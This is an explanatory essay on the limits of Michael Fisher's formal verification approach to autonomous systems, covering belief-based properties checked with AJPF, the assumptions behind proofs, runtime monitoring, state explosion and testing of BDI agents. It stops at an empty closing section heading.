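# Criticisms and limits of Michael Fisher's formal verification approach to autonomous systems

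## What Fisher's approach proves

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a stated property. Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, applies it to autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that decide what to do without direct human intervention. Fisher argues that such a system should make its important decisions in a small symbolic program, separate from the rest of the system, and that engineers should prove that this program's choices follow stated rules. Critics of the approach, and of formal verification more generally, point out that the program's beliefs about the world may be false, that exhaustive checking soon takes a great deal of computation, and that modern systems rely on machine learning. How serious these objections are depends on what the proof establishes, which is narrower than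 "proved safe" suggests.

Fisher holds a Royal Academy of Engineering Chair in Emerging Technologies. His page, *Michael Fisher*, lists a 40% secondment to the UK's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, where he advises on robotics and autonomous systems. It also lists his work on British and IEEE standards for fail-safe design. He came to the subject from logic. His publications, listed on the University of Liverpool's *Research Highlights* page, begin with logical descriptions that a computer can run directly as programs. They then move to automated proof in temporal logic (the logic of "always" and "eventually"), software agents, and finally satellites, unmanned aircraft and robots. His main collaborator is Louise Dennis, also at Manchester, and their book *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* (Dennis and Fisher, 2023) covers the approach at length.

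### Decisions, control and hardware

Fisher, Dennis and Matt Webster set out the proposal in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2013). They divide a typical autonomous system into three layers. The decision layer, at the top, makes high-level choices, such as which goal to pursue, which route to take and whether to abort. The control system below it carries out those choices, for instance by constantly making small adjustments to hold a heading. The hardware is at the bottom. They assign formal proof to the decision layer, mathematics and simulation to the control system, and physical testing to the hardware.

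This division makes proof feasible. A control system works with continuous quantities, such as speed and position, while the decision layer may only need an indication of whether the vehicle is roughly where it should be. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) put a translator between the two that turns sensor readings into percepts, which are discrete items of information such as "thruster x is broken". The decision layer then has a finite number of distinct situations to handle, and a computer can go through them one by one.

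The older alternative is a hybrid automaton, a single mathematical model in which every discrete state has equations for how the physical quantities evolve, so it covers both the physics and the choices. Dennis and colleagues object that verifying such models scales badly as the decisions become more complex. Engineers often cope by leaving out the decision-making and allowing any outcome, so the check reports dangers that the real decision-maker would have ruled out. Dennis and colleagues describe their own method as complementary, because they examine the choices closely and take the results about the control system from someone else's analysis.

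It is unclear how many real systems have this layered structure. In Luke Muehlhauser's 2014 interview, *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher had only anecdotal evidence, from conversations with aerospace and car industry engineers, that it was becoming more common. He counts any system with a separate module for high-level decisions, whether or not its builders call that module an agent. He also said that the decision program should be as small as possible because verification is resource-intensive. Planning software therefore sits in the lower layers and produces plans for the decision program to choose from.

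### A program made of beliefs and plans

Fisher calls the program in the decision layer a rational agent, meaning it has explicit reasons for its choices and can report them. He and Dennis write such programs in the BDI style, short for belief, desire, intention. Beliefs are stored entries that the program consults for information about itself and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are the agent's long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is now pursuing. The programmer also supplies a set of plans, each specifying when it applies and what to do.

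A very small example comes from Dennis and two Manchester colleagues, working without Fisher. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, gave a wheeled robot for nuclear inspection an agent whose only job is to stop the robot when it gets too close to an obstacle. They wrote the agent in Gwendolen, the BDI language that Fisher and Dennis use in much of their work. It has one plan:

`+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;`

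The trigger, before the colon, is that the agent has just acquired the belief `too_close`. The braces hold any further condition, and `True` means there is none. The steps after the arrow send the stop command and then add the belief `stopped`. Separate code takes the shortest reading from the laser scanner and supplies the percept `too_close` when that reading falls below five centimetres, so the agent never handles a distance.

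### How the checker works

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) describe in *Model checking agent programming languages*, is the tool that checks Gwendolen programs. Ordinary model checking explores every possible execution of a model of a system and checks a property on each. AJPF does the same with the program itself, which is called program model checking. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) say in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* that the main benefit is that AJPF checks the code the agent will run, and does so before the robot operates, so the check does not slow it down.

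To set up a check, the engineer goes through the agent's program and lists every percept that could reach it. AJPF then runs the agent in an artificial environment that supplies percepts each time the agent looks at the world, and it tries every combination over the whole check. Three yes-or-no percepts give eight combinations at each look, and ten give 1,024. This growth becomes a serious practical problem in larger systems.

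Some of these combinations could never occur in reality, but Dennis and colleagues include them on purpose. A model that allows everything the real environment can do, and possibly more, is called an over-approximation. If an agent keeps to a safety rule throughout such a model, it also keeps to it in every situation that can really happen. This approach produces occasional false alarms, when the agent breaks the rule only in a situation that cannot arise. The engineer can then exclude that situation by adding an explicit assumption, written as a logical statement that readers can dispute.

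For each sequence of percepts, AJPF follows every path the program can take. It runs on a modified Java virtual machine that records the points where execution could have gone differently, so it can go back and try the other branches. AJPF looks for a counterexample, a run that satisfies the property's negation and so shows how the program can violate the property. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds on every execution of the program in that environment. Testing is faster but cannot give this assurance, because it always leaves some executions untried. Theorem proving can give it, but usually needs an expert.

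The verification result depends heavily on which percepts the environment supplies. The verification environment printed in *Safe-ROS* supplies the percept `stopped` at random but never supplies `too_close`. If used on its own, it would never trigger the agent's one plan, and any property that begins "whenever the agent believes it is too close" would hold trivially. The listing is only an extract, so the percept may well come from elsewhere, and the robot did stop every time in the laboratory tests. But AJPF would report success whether or not the environment supplied `too_close`, so readers can tell the two cases apart only by checking the environment as well as the result.

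### Why the property is about beliefs

Ideally an engineer would prove that nothing bad ever happens. In temporal logic this is

□¬bad

where "bad" stands for some dangerous state of affairs, ¬ means "not", and □ means "at all future moments". Dennis and colleagues replace it with

□B¬bad

where B means "the agent believes that". The whole now reads: at every moment, the agent believes that nothing bad is happening. Requirements that something good should happen change in the same way, from ◇good to ◇B good, with ◇ meaning "at some future moment". To check □¬bad one needs a model of the world. To check □B¬bad one needs only the agent's store of beliefs, which AJPF can read directly.

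The paper paraphrases the new formula as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is slightly weaker than the formula itself. An agent with no information believes neither that things are bad nor that they are fine. In AJPF's property language, B applies only to simple named facts, so an engineer has to choose between □¬B bad and □B safe. An ignorant agent satisfies the first but fails the second, which requires it to believe the named fact "safe". For anything that matters, the stricter second version looks like the right one.

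The same language has symbols for goals, actions and intentions. One of the paper's examples concerns a robot searching a collapsed building:

B found_human → ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free)

If the robot believes it has found a trapped person, it eventually either believes the person is free or intends (I) to free them. A property like this covers the agent's reasons as well as its actions, which a check on outward behaviour could not do.

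Fisher's best-known illustration is an unmanned aircraft. Human pilots follow the Rules of the Air, one of which requires two aircraft that approach each other head-on to turn right. Webster, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, wrote a Gwendolen agent to take the pilot's place and checked it against a selection of the rules. The head-on rule comes out as

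□(B head_on → B turning_right)

or, in words: whenever the agent believes that an object is approaching head-on, it believes that it is turning right. Suppose the programmer had also written a plan for low fuel, and that this plan took priority over avoiding a collision. Test pilots might fly for months without meeting both conditions at once. AJPF would try the combination as a matter of course and return the run in which the aircraft held its course. Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014), in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, later gave 23 properties based on the rules, and combined the formal check with flight simulation.

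Proofs of this kind can be weaker than the requirement they start from. The nuclear robot is required to stop immediately, but AJPF cannot express explicit timing, so Benjumea and colleagues proved that if the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. An agent that took an hour to stop would still satisfy this property. They acknowledge this and leave real-time checking to future work. The plan also adds the belief `stopped` straight after sending the command, without consulting any sensor, so the proof does not establish that the wheels stop. To cover the step between the command and the wheels, the team separately proved, on a model of the connecting software, that a stop request overrides every movement command, and then tested the robot.

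### The standard of a competent pilot

One reason Fisher and his co-authors gave in the 2013 article for verifying choices instead of outcomes is that no model of the world is exact. A proof that nothing bad ever happens applies only to the model, and any model of wind, machinery and other people's behaviour rests on assumptions that may fail. Dennis and colleagues add that these assumptions tend to be deep inside the model, hidden from the people relying on the result and sometimes from the modellers too.

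The other reason is that we expect a human pilot to make a competent effort with the information available, not to guarantee that there will never be a collision. Fisher argues that a program taking over the pilot's decisions should meet the same standard, and a proof about its beliefs and choices is one way to show that it does.

The point about models is hard to dispute. The comparison with a pilot seems weaker, because we also expect pilots to see well and recognise what they see, and a proof about the agent's choices does not establish that its percepts are accurate. Fisher does not claim that such a proof is enough. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher et al., 2020) calls the check of the aircraft agent against the Rules of the Air "necessary, though not sufficient" for broader confidence in autonomous aircraft.

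Fisher's approach can prove that an agent will never choose an option it believes is unsafe. Dennis and colleagues write that any guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects".

The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Chair in Emerging Technologies 2019* gives a more ambitious description of the work, according to which Fisher's techniques will show by formal proof that autonomous systems "always make the safest and most ethical decisions". Showing that a decision is the safest requires comparing options, which □B¬bad does not do. An engineer could write a property that does, such as that the agent always takes the option it ranks as least harmful, and Fisher and Dennis have published work on verifying ethical choices. AJPF could then confirm that the agent follows its ranking, but the ranking would still come from the programmer, and the facts used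 to apply it would still come from the sensors.

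## When the agent's beliefs do not match the world

A system can satisfy every property that AJPF has verified and still hurt someone, because AJPF cannot tell whether the agent's beliefs are true or whether the designer's rule covers everything that matters. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018), which Fisher co-wrote, concedes that the proof cannot guarantee good behaviour if the real environment falls outside the model it used. Fisher and his co-authors accept these limits but argue that engineers can write down what the proof assumes about the world and find separate evidence for it.

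### Finding a person, or believing so

Dennis and colleagues put a search robot on a three-by-three grid that stands for a collapsed building, with a person in one of the squares. The robot moves from square to square until its sensors report a person or it has marked every square as empty, and then it may leave. Using AJPF, they proved that the robot never believes it can leave unless it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty. They also proved that if the robot never believes it detects a person, it eventually believes it has been in all nine squares.

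Neither result establishes that the robot finds anyone. To establish that, the paper defines finding as the robot being in the same square as the person and believing that it detects them. It then adds three assumptions.

- Correct sensors: at every moment, the robot believes it detects a person if and only if the person is in its square.
- Correct movement: at every moment, the robot believes it is in a square if and only if it is.
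- The person stays in one square throughout.

Suppose the robot never believes it detects the person. By AJPF's second result, it eventually believes it has been in all nine squares, and since its movement is correct, it really has. It was therefore in the person's square at some point, where correct sensors would have made it believe it detected the person. This contradicts the assumption, so the robot must at some point believe it detects the person, and since its sensors are correct, the person is really there. An automatic theorem prover confirmed the result for the nine squares.

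Dennis and colleagues point out that the proof fails without the third assumption. A person who can crawl might move into a square that the robot has already marked as empty. The program never sends the robot back to such squares, so the robot concludes that the area is empty and leaves while the person is still inside, even though both properties that AJPF proved remain true.

A sensor that misses an unconscious person would have the same effect. The movement assumption also covers the robot's beliefs about its location, because the program adds the belief that the robot is in a new square just before sending the command to go there. If the wheels jam in the rubble, the robot crosses off squares it never entered.

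The paper then adds a second robot that lifts rubble. With this robot, the proof also has to assume that every message between the robots arrives, and it shows only that the lifter believes the person is free. One version of the lifter keeps working until its sensors report that the rubble is clear. Because the sensors might never report this, the team could not prove that this version comes to believe the person is free. They proved instead that it forms the intention to free the person.

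### A car with a bad distance reading

Adaptive cruise control shows the same gap with numbers. Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, a conference paper from 2011, used the equations of motion to prove that cars following certain rules never collide. Under these rules a moving car may accelerate only if it is far enough behind the car in front, and otherwise it must brake. Dennis and colleagues wrote a Gwendolen agent that receives the percept `safe` when the distance is sufficient. AJPF proved

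□(A accelerate → B safe)

where A means "the agent takes the action". In words, the car accelerates only when it believes that the gap is safe.

With the symbols renamed, the rule from Loos and colleagues for a safe gap is

gap > v_f²/2b − v_l²/2c + (a/b + 1)(at²/2 + tv_f)

Here v_f and v_l are the speeds of the follower and the leader, b is the weakest braking the follower can rely on, c is the strongest braking the leader might use, a is the follower's maximum acceleration and t is its reaction time. The first two terms compare the stopping distances of the two cars. The last term covers the worst case, in which the follower accelerates for the whole reaction time and then must lose the extra speed.

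For example, using numbers that come from neither paper, suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², acceleration of 2 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.5 s. Both stopping distances are 40 m, so they cancel out. The remaining term is 1.4 × (0.25 + 10), so the gap must exceed 14.35 m.

Suppose the true gap is 12 m but the sensor reads 17 m. The software compares 17 with 14.35 and supplies `safe`, so the agent accelerates. If the leader brakes hard at that moment, the follower hits it about 3.7 seconds later, at a closing speed of 3.5 m/s. The verified property remains true throughout. The proof by Loos and colleagues does not cover this case either, because their model allows for late readings but treats the distances as exact.

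Dennis and colleagues say that they assume `safe` is calculated correctly. This is reasonable for their purpose, which was to show that the agent's extra behaviour, such as trying to reach the speed limit, does not break the safety rule. An engineer who knew that the sensor never overestimated the gap by more than 5 m could require a measured gap of 19.35 m, but the evidence for the 5 m limit would have to come from tests of the sensor.

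The formula that Dennis and colleagues print also appears to be wrong, because it lacks the term tv_f, the distance the car covers at its current speed during the reaction time. With the numbers above, the printed version would require a gap of only 0.35 m. This may be just a copying error, and the simulator may well have used the right formula. But AJPF would give the same answer either way, because the agent receives only the word `safe`.

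### A rule that leaves something out

The designer's definition of "bad" can also be incomplete. Ferrando and colleagues checked a cruise-control agent against the property that, once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. The agent satisfied this property, but it also overrode the driver, braking in unsafe conditions even while the driver was pressing the accelerator. Ferrando and colleagues write that it is "widely considered important" that an autonomous vehicle should not do this, but the property did not cover it.

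When the team rewrote the program to leave the driver in charge, the original property became false, because a driver who keeps accelerating in danger can stop the car from ever braking. A model checker cannot decide whether the driver's control or braking in danger should take priority, so a person has to make that decision.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, published in a journal in 2021, explicitly leaves aside what makes a decision good. It notes that a car may sometimes need to break a rule, such as by driving briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. It also says that engineers cannot yet turn written standards into formal specifications that a tool can check, and that most standards say little about autonomy or uncertainty.

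The framework breaks certification down by layer, which should help a regulator decide what evidence to ask for, but it does little to address how the layers interact. A false percept starts in the sensors and causes harm when the decision program acts on it, so approving each layer separately would not be enough to approve the whole system.

There is a good case for recording an agent's reasons, though they are mostly useful after something has gone wrong. A car may speed because it has the wrong speed limit stored, or because it believes that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. If the agent's beliefs are explicit, an investigator can tell these cases apart and work out whether to fix the sensor or the rule.

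### Explicit assumptions and unexpected inputs

One of Fisher's replies is that his method makes the assumptions explicit. The rescue example supports this, because the proof could not be completed until someone wrote down the assumption that the person stays still. A field test with a dummy could succeed every time without anyone noticing that it relied on the same assumption.

But this works only for assumptions that can be expressed in the language of the proof. Modelling the building as a grid already assumes that it consists of nine squares and that the robot can reach all of them, so nobody had to list those assumptions. Listing an assumption also does not make it true. No real sensor is correct at every moment, so the theorem about finding the person does not strictly apply to any real robot. Dennis and colleagues admit that, in their satellite example, nobody is likely to be able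 to guarantee that manoeuvres always succeed.

Another reply is over-approximation, which includes combinations of percepts that seem absurd, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once. Dennis and colleagues doubt that this combination is impossible, since a faulty sensor could report both.

The best evidence for this reply comes from the satellites. The team had already tested the agent in simulation, with a "gremlin" program that inserted hardware faults, and on a physical test rig. Checking the agent with AJPF then revealed cases it did not handle, such as a thruster reported as broken again after a successful repair. The programmers added plans for these cases.

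Over-approximation helps much less with false percepts. AJPF explored the run in which `safe` arrives and the car accelerates, and passed it because accelerating is an acceptable response to `safe`. The check also omits any hazard for which there is no percept. Timing can restrict the check further, as in the satellite work, which assumed for simplicity that the agent's reasoning takes no time and so let percepts change only when the agent acted.

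### Monitoring the assumptions

Trying every combination also takes a lot of computation, so engineers often add assumptions to rule some out. Ferrando and colleagues propose checking these assumptions with runtime verification, which checks a system against a formal property while it runs. They write one description of the environment and use it to generate both the situations that AJPF explores and a monitor for the running system.

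The team tried this on the program that leaves the driver in charge. They used AJPF to confirm that the program satisfies the property if the driver never accelerates in unsafe conditions. They then accelerated in unsafe conditions in a motorway simulator and caused a crash. The monitor logged the violation at the moment of the unsafe acceleration.

The car could still crash even though the monitor worked. Dennis's keynote paper *Verifying Autonomous Systems* mentions logging the violation, handing control to a human or entering a fail-safe mode, but leaves open which to choose. Handing control to a human would not help much here, since the human caused the violation.

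The monitor is fast enough. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) measured about half a millisecond per event, in which time a car at 20 m/s travels one centimetre. The monitor's inputs are the harder problem. It receives reports of the agent's actions and of the beliefs that the sensor software adds or removes. In the example with the 12 m gap, it would receive `safe` followed by an acceleration, and it would raise no alarm because that sequence is permitted.

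A monitor like this can catch beliefs that conflict with each other. It can also catch an action that does not have its expected result, because engineers can require that a particular belief follow a particular action. It would need a second source, such as another sensor, to catch a distance that is plausible but wrong.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), which comes from outside Fisher's group, describes how to calculate the weakest assumption about perception under which the rest of the system still satisfies its safety property. A monitor then checks the perception network's outputs against that assumption. The sensors need not always be right, which seems sensible, since an error of two metres hardly matters when the gap is eighty. The guarantee still depends on the model of the rest of the system.

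Fisher does not think monitoring can replace verification. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, workshop slides with the same title as the 2013 article, Fisher (2021) describes an approach he calls "far too popular": build an autonomous system, let it do what it wants, and use runtime verification to flag anything bad that it does or is about to do. He does not explain his objection in the slides, but one reason may be that the warning can come too late. In the cruise-control example, if the leader brakes just as the follower starts to accelerate at 12 m, then half a second later even full braking will not prevent the collision.

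Fisher does not oppose monitors as such. *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) describes using them together with other formal methods and simulation. Once a monitored assumption fails, though, the proof no longer applies, and the monitor provides only an alarm unless the engineers have also built a safe response to it.

### Putting numbers on sensor errors

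No sensor is always right. When their paper first appeared in 2013, Dennis and colleagues hoped to calculate how reliable an agent is from the reliability of its sensors and actions. In their example, if sensors and actions are each reliable 98% of the time, then 97% of the time the agent does not believe that things have gone wrong. They had begun to link AJPF to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities.

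Fisher is much less hopeful in his 2021 slides. He states that all probabilistic models of real environments are wrong, "often very wrong", and that we do not know how wrong. With complex feedback controllers, such as those trained by deep reinforcement learning, small errors in the model can have huge effects. He concludes that evidence from such models is weak.

The 2013 theorem and the 2021 warning are logically compatible. The theorem would be conditional, so it could be correct even if the real figure is not 98%, and the warning is about whether anyone knows the real figure. In practice, the warning removes much of the theorem's value, because someone has to supply that figure.

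A single error rate also doesn't show whether errors cluster. Suppose a crash requires three wrong readings in a row. With a 2% error rate, the chance of a crash is about eight in a million if errors are independent. If errors come in long runs, as they might in fog, it could be close to two in a hundred. A cautious lower bound on the sensor's reliability, based on tests in bad conditions, would be easier to defend than an exact figure. Even with such a bound, the 2013 theorem would only be about what the agent believes.

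### Joining the evidence

Fisher's broader answer is heterogeneous verification, which combines evidence from the different methods he assigns to different layers. The 2021 slides also call for practical tests of the whole system, which are the right way to check for a distance sensor that reads 5 m too long. The difficulty is combining a proof about one part of the system with tests of another.

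Dennis gives an example in which a rescue rover must go to its charger when it needs power. The argument has four steps:

- If the agent that carries out plans believes the battery is low, and the charger is not already its goal, it sends a recharge message.
- If the agent that chooses goals believes a recharge is needed, it makes the charger the target.
- Every route that the route planner suggests includes the target.
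- If the first agent believes the charger is its goal and has a route there, it instructs the control system to follow the route.

The statements about agents suit AJPF, while the team proved the one about routes in Event-B, a method for proving properties of mathematical models. Together, the four statements imply that if the agent believes the battery is low, the rover is instructed to drive to the charger. If the battery monitor reports half charge when the battery is nearly flat, the rover is stranded even though all four statements are still true. Dennis says the verification would ideally include some analysis of the battery monitor too.

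*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell, Fisher and colleagues, 2022; revised August 2026) makes this kind of argument more systematic. It deals with robots built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. Each node has a contract stating its assumptions and guarantees. Inference rules combine the contracts to derive properties of the whole robot, and a tool called VANDA turns the contracts into runtime monitors. The main example is a rover that inspects a nuclear site.

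This goes further than the certification framework because it lets engineers derive a property of the whole robot from statements about its parts. But some of the gap remains, because engineers simplify the network of nodes by hand, leaving some out and merging others, and they still have to check that the contracts match the real requirements. The paper also does not formally link the contracts to every verification method. A contract may do no more than guide the choice of tests, and the team expects testing to be the usual method for machine-learning components. If engineers verify a camera node's contract by testing, any conclusion about the robot that relies on that contract also relies on those tests, however rigorous the derivation.

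Changing verification methods can introduce another mismatch. In an earlier study of an inspection rover, some of the same researchers could not use their first tool to verify the route planner on grids larger than four by four. They switched to Event-B and verified a simplified planner on grids of any size, but they say the simplification may have reduced accuracy.

*Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the contract method, discusses how to define a level of confidence for each component's verification. A regulator could then at least see which contracts have the weakest support. The evidence also has to stay current after deployment. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) observes that engineers often keep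 development-time and runtime evidence separate, so the safety argument is fragmented and cannot adapt when the system changes.

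## How state explosion limits what can be checked

Verification can take a lot of computation even when the proof leaves out the physics. If k yes-or-no percepts are independent, AJPF must supply 2^k combinations each time the agent acts, and n actions allow up to 2^(kn) input sequences. Eight percepts and three actions allow up to about 17 million. Many of these sequences leave the program in the same situation, and AJPF merges them, so it usually explores far fewer states. But each extra percept can still double the work at every step, a kind of growth called state explosion.

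### The satellite experiment

The best measurements come from the satellites that Dennis and colleagues checked. A satellite in low Earth orbit can communicate with a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to handle many faults alone. The agent had to move its satellite to an assigned place in a formation and keep it there. Each of the satellite's three thrusters had two fuel lines. If the first line ruptured, the agent could switch to the second, and if that failed too, it aborted the manoeuvre. The agent's program was about 85 lines long, and the team had not originally written it with verification in mind.

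The agent's percepts covered whether it was close to a position, whether a thruster was broken, which fuel line a thruster was using, and whether a plan for reaching a position was ready. Eight possible positions and three thrusters with two fuel lines each give 25 yes-or-no percepts, or about 34 million combinations per action. The team therefore supplied only a few of the percepts and considered only the middle position in a line of satellites. They ran the checks on a dual-core 2.8 GHz MacBook with 8 GB of memory.

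| Thrusters that could fail | Property | Percepts | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | If planning and manoeuvres succeed, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 2 | 33 | 10 s |
| x, y and z | If planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 8 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| x only | If planning, manoeuvres and repairs succeed, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 4 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |

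The property for all three thrusters is weak, because an agent that noticed a broken thruster and did nothing would still satisfy it. An engineer would want the property for thruster x, which requires the agent to recover. Extending it to y and z means also assuming, for each thruster, that switching fuel lines works and that a failure never forces an abort. AJPF converts the property into an automaton that tracks each run's progress towards satisfying or violating it. With the extra assumptions, this automaton was too large to build in reasonable time. So a longer property can cause state explosion, just as a longer list of percepts can.

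The program treats the three thrusters alike, so the result for x probably holds for y or z failing alone, but it does not cover two thrusters failing together. For efficiency, the team also left thruster failures out of their checks on the agent leading the formation, so they did not check how the leader responds when a satellite reports that it has aborted.

The number of states is a poor predictor of running time. One check on the leader took 1 hour 5 minutes for only 3,333 states, almost as long as the check on the single satellite, which had 16,609 states. Dennis and colleagues explain that generating a new state takes longer when the agent has to make many logical deductions from its beliefs. The leader makes many such deductions, for instance when it works out whether every position in the formation has an assigned satellite.

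Even these restricted checks exposed another fault that simulation and physical testing had missed, besides the thruster that breaks again after a repair. The agent had no suitable plan for a thruster that breaks after the agent has already aborted. Both faults involve information changing quickly, and to find them a tester would have to think of the sequence and time it correctly. This is good evidence that exhaustive checking is worth doing on a small program.

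Dennis and colleagues call the technology "actually very *slow*" and describe this as their most urgent problem. Modern computers are faster than that laptop, but if each percept doubles the work, a machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more percepts.

### Keeping the agent small

Fisher told Muehlhauser that verifying very large agents is likely to be infeasible, so his main reply is to keep the decision program small. He thinks that the rules stay fairly readable as their number grows, but that the proof methods scale badly. When Muehlhauser asked about systems with 100,000 rules, Fisher said he hoped a symbolic language would reduce this to 1,000 rules, or even 100.

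Some complexity really does disappear this way. The satellite agent, for example, needs no rules about fuel pressure.

Other complexity is moved outside the check rather than removed. Separate software calculates the satellite's manoeuvres, and the agent passes the resulting plan to the control system without examining it. In the AJPF check, the single word `plan` therefore stood for every possible manoeuvre, so the checker could not distinguish a safe manoeuvre from one that sent the satellite into its neighbour. The proof assumes that carrying out a plan brings the satellite to the right position, and someone else has to justify that assumption.

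This division of labour is reasonable, but it means we can infer little from the agent's size about how much work verifying the whole system takes. An agent that chooses between a planner's options can do no better than the best of them. Fisher also expects the high-level agent to become more complex as applications become more sophisticated, which will make it harder to keep small.

### Ways to reduce the work

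Property-based slicing removes the parts of a program that don't affect the property being checked. Fisher co-wrote the 2009 paper on this technique for agents. Winikoff (2010) reports in *Assurance of Agent Systems* that slicing cut checking time by around 25% on the two examples its developers tried. That saving is useful but small compared with state explosion, because a single extra percept that doubles the work would more than cancel it.

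Checking agents separately should help much more. In the formation, one check of the leader explored 1,381 states in about 18 minutes, and one check of a follower explored 472 in about three and a half minutes. Checking the leader together with four such followers could, in the worst case, have meant exploring the product of their state counts, about 70 trillion states. Dennis and colleagues did not run a joint check, so they did not measure the gain.

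This approach requires more assumptions. The proof for the leader assumes that every satellite eventually reports that it is in position. The team took the list of possible messages from the other agents' programs, so the checks do not cover corrupted messages or messages from an unknown agent.

Another option is to have AJPF build the model and a different tool check it. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* (2018), Dennis, Fisher and Webster exported models of a formation leader to SPIN, a fast and mature model checker. They checked six properties of increasing length. The shortest took 11 minutes 20 seconds in AJPF alone and 11 minutes 21 seconds with SPIN. The fifth took 22 minutes 14 seconds in AJPF alone and 22 minutes 10 seconds with SPIN.

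Exporting the model to SPIN brought almost no gain because SPIN's share of the work took only 4 to 24 seconds. Nearly all the time went into building the model, which means running the agent's program, and the Java code that interprets it, through every possible path. Exporting did help with the sixth property. AJPF could not check it alone because it ran out of memory for the property's automaton, but with SPIN the check took 22 minutes 27 seconds.

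Reusing one model for several properties saves more time. Checking the first five properties separately in AJPF took about 80 minutes in total. Going by the published times, building the largest model once and checking all five in SPIN would take roughly 23 minutes.

Exporting a model to a second tool has drawbacks too. When AJPF checks that something eventually happens, it can stop following a run once that thing has happened, but an exported model meant for checking many properties has to include the rest of the run. Slicing is harder, because parts irrelevant to one property may matter for another. A regulator might also want evidence that the second tool is reliable.

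Dennis and colleagues also exported models to the probabilistic model checker PRISM. For their largest unmanned aircraft example, AJPF took 19 seconds to generate a 408-state model for PRISM, and 13 seconds to check a similar property without probabilities, using 343 states. Exporting to PRISM therefore doesn't save time, and the reason to do it is to check properties that involve probability. Other researchers have built a tool that can export to NuSMV, another model checker, but Dennis and colleagues give no timings for it.

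### Testing as an alternative

Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) argue in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* that BDI programs are also hard to test, which matters because engineers might prefer to rely on tests when exhaustive checking takes so much computation. Their argument is about BDI programs in general, so it applies to Fisher's agents but is not aimed at them.

Winikoff and Cranefield measure difficulty by counting the paths through a program. Suppose an agent has two plans for a goal, one with actions a, b and c and the other with d and e. If nothing fails, there are two paths. But any action can fail, and a BDI agent whose plan fails tries another one. Counting every run, including those in which both plans fail, gives 19 paths. They found that trying another plan after a failure increased the number of paths much more than they had expected.

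The number of paths through an agent program grows quickly with the number of plans. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) gives more than six trillion paths for a program with 42 plans and more than 10^107 for one with 273. Fisher's target of 100 rules falls between these two sizes, so even a program that is small by his standards could have far too many paths to test. A model checker can handle larger programs than these figures suggest because it merges paths that reach the same state.

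A less demanding standard is to take every branch of the program at least once. This is feasible, since it needs only 141 tests for the smaller program and 6,391 for the larger one. However, Winikoff points out that testers generally regard this standard as a minimum, and that there is a case for covering every path when a program's behaviour depends on its history. Tests that took every branch of the satellite's program could still have missed its faults, which depended on the order of events.

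These results favour exhaustive checking where it is feasible. But Winikoff and Cranefield also wrote in 2014 that formal methods for agents were not yet ready for real-world use. Winikoff had criticised AJPF directly in 2010, calling the programs it had checked "toy" programs and giving a six-line example with three agents. This criticism applies less to the later satellite agent, which had already controlled hardware on a test rig, although the team could check it only with restricted inputs.

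Winikoff's experiment suggests how to combine the two methods. In it, a simulated robot collects rubbish from a grid and takes it to bins. With small limits on the amount of rubbish, a two-square grid had 33,600 starting situations and a four-square grid had about 36 million. Running the program from all of them took less than 3 seconds for the smaller grid and just under 44 minutes for the larger one.

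A hundred random tests found two kinds of error. A thousand took less than half a second, far less time than the exhaustive run, and found all four kinds that the exhaustive run had found in grids with at least one bin. But only the exhaustive run could show that a thousand tests had been enough, and only for grids of that size.

Winikoff also draws on evidence that many errors show up in small versions of a problem. This is a good reason to run restricted checks like those on the satellites, but it does not make them proof about the full system. Winikoff accepts that proof has another advantage, which is that proofs about separate goals can be combined in a way that separate tests cannot. If one proof shows that a first goal always succeeds and leaves the conditions that a second goal needs, engineers can combine it with a proof about the second goal.

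Winikoff's broader concern is that proofs about code address only a small part of the problem. Donald MacKenzie, whom Winikoff cites, analysed roughly 1,100 computer-related deaths up to 1992 and attributed over 90% to faulty interaction between people and computers and no more than 3% to software bugs. Those figures are old, and the share due to software could well be higher in autonomous systems, which make decisions that human operators used to make. The figures are still a reason for a regulator not to spend the whole safety budget on verifying a program. Winikoff wants verification to cover more, and later co-wrote the certification framework published by Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2021). Research on testing also continues. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) examines how to represent BDI agents as sequences of events in a simulator.

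### What AI-written proofs change

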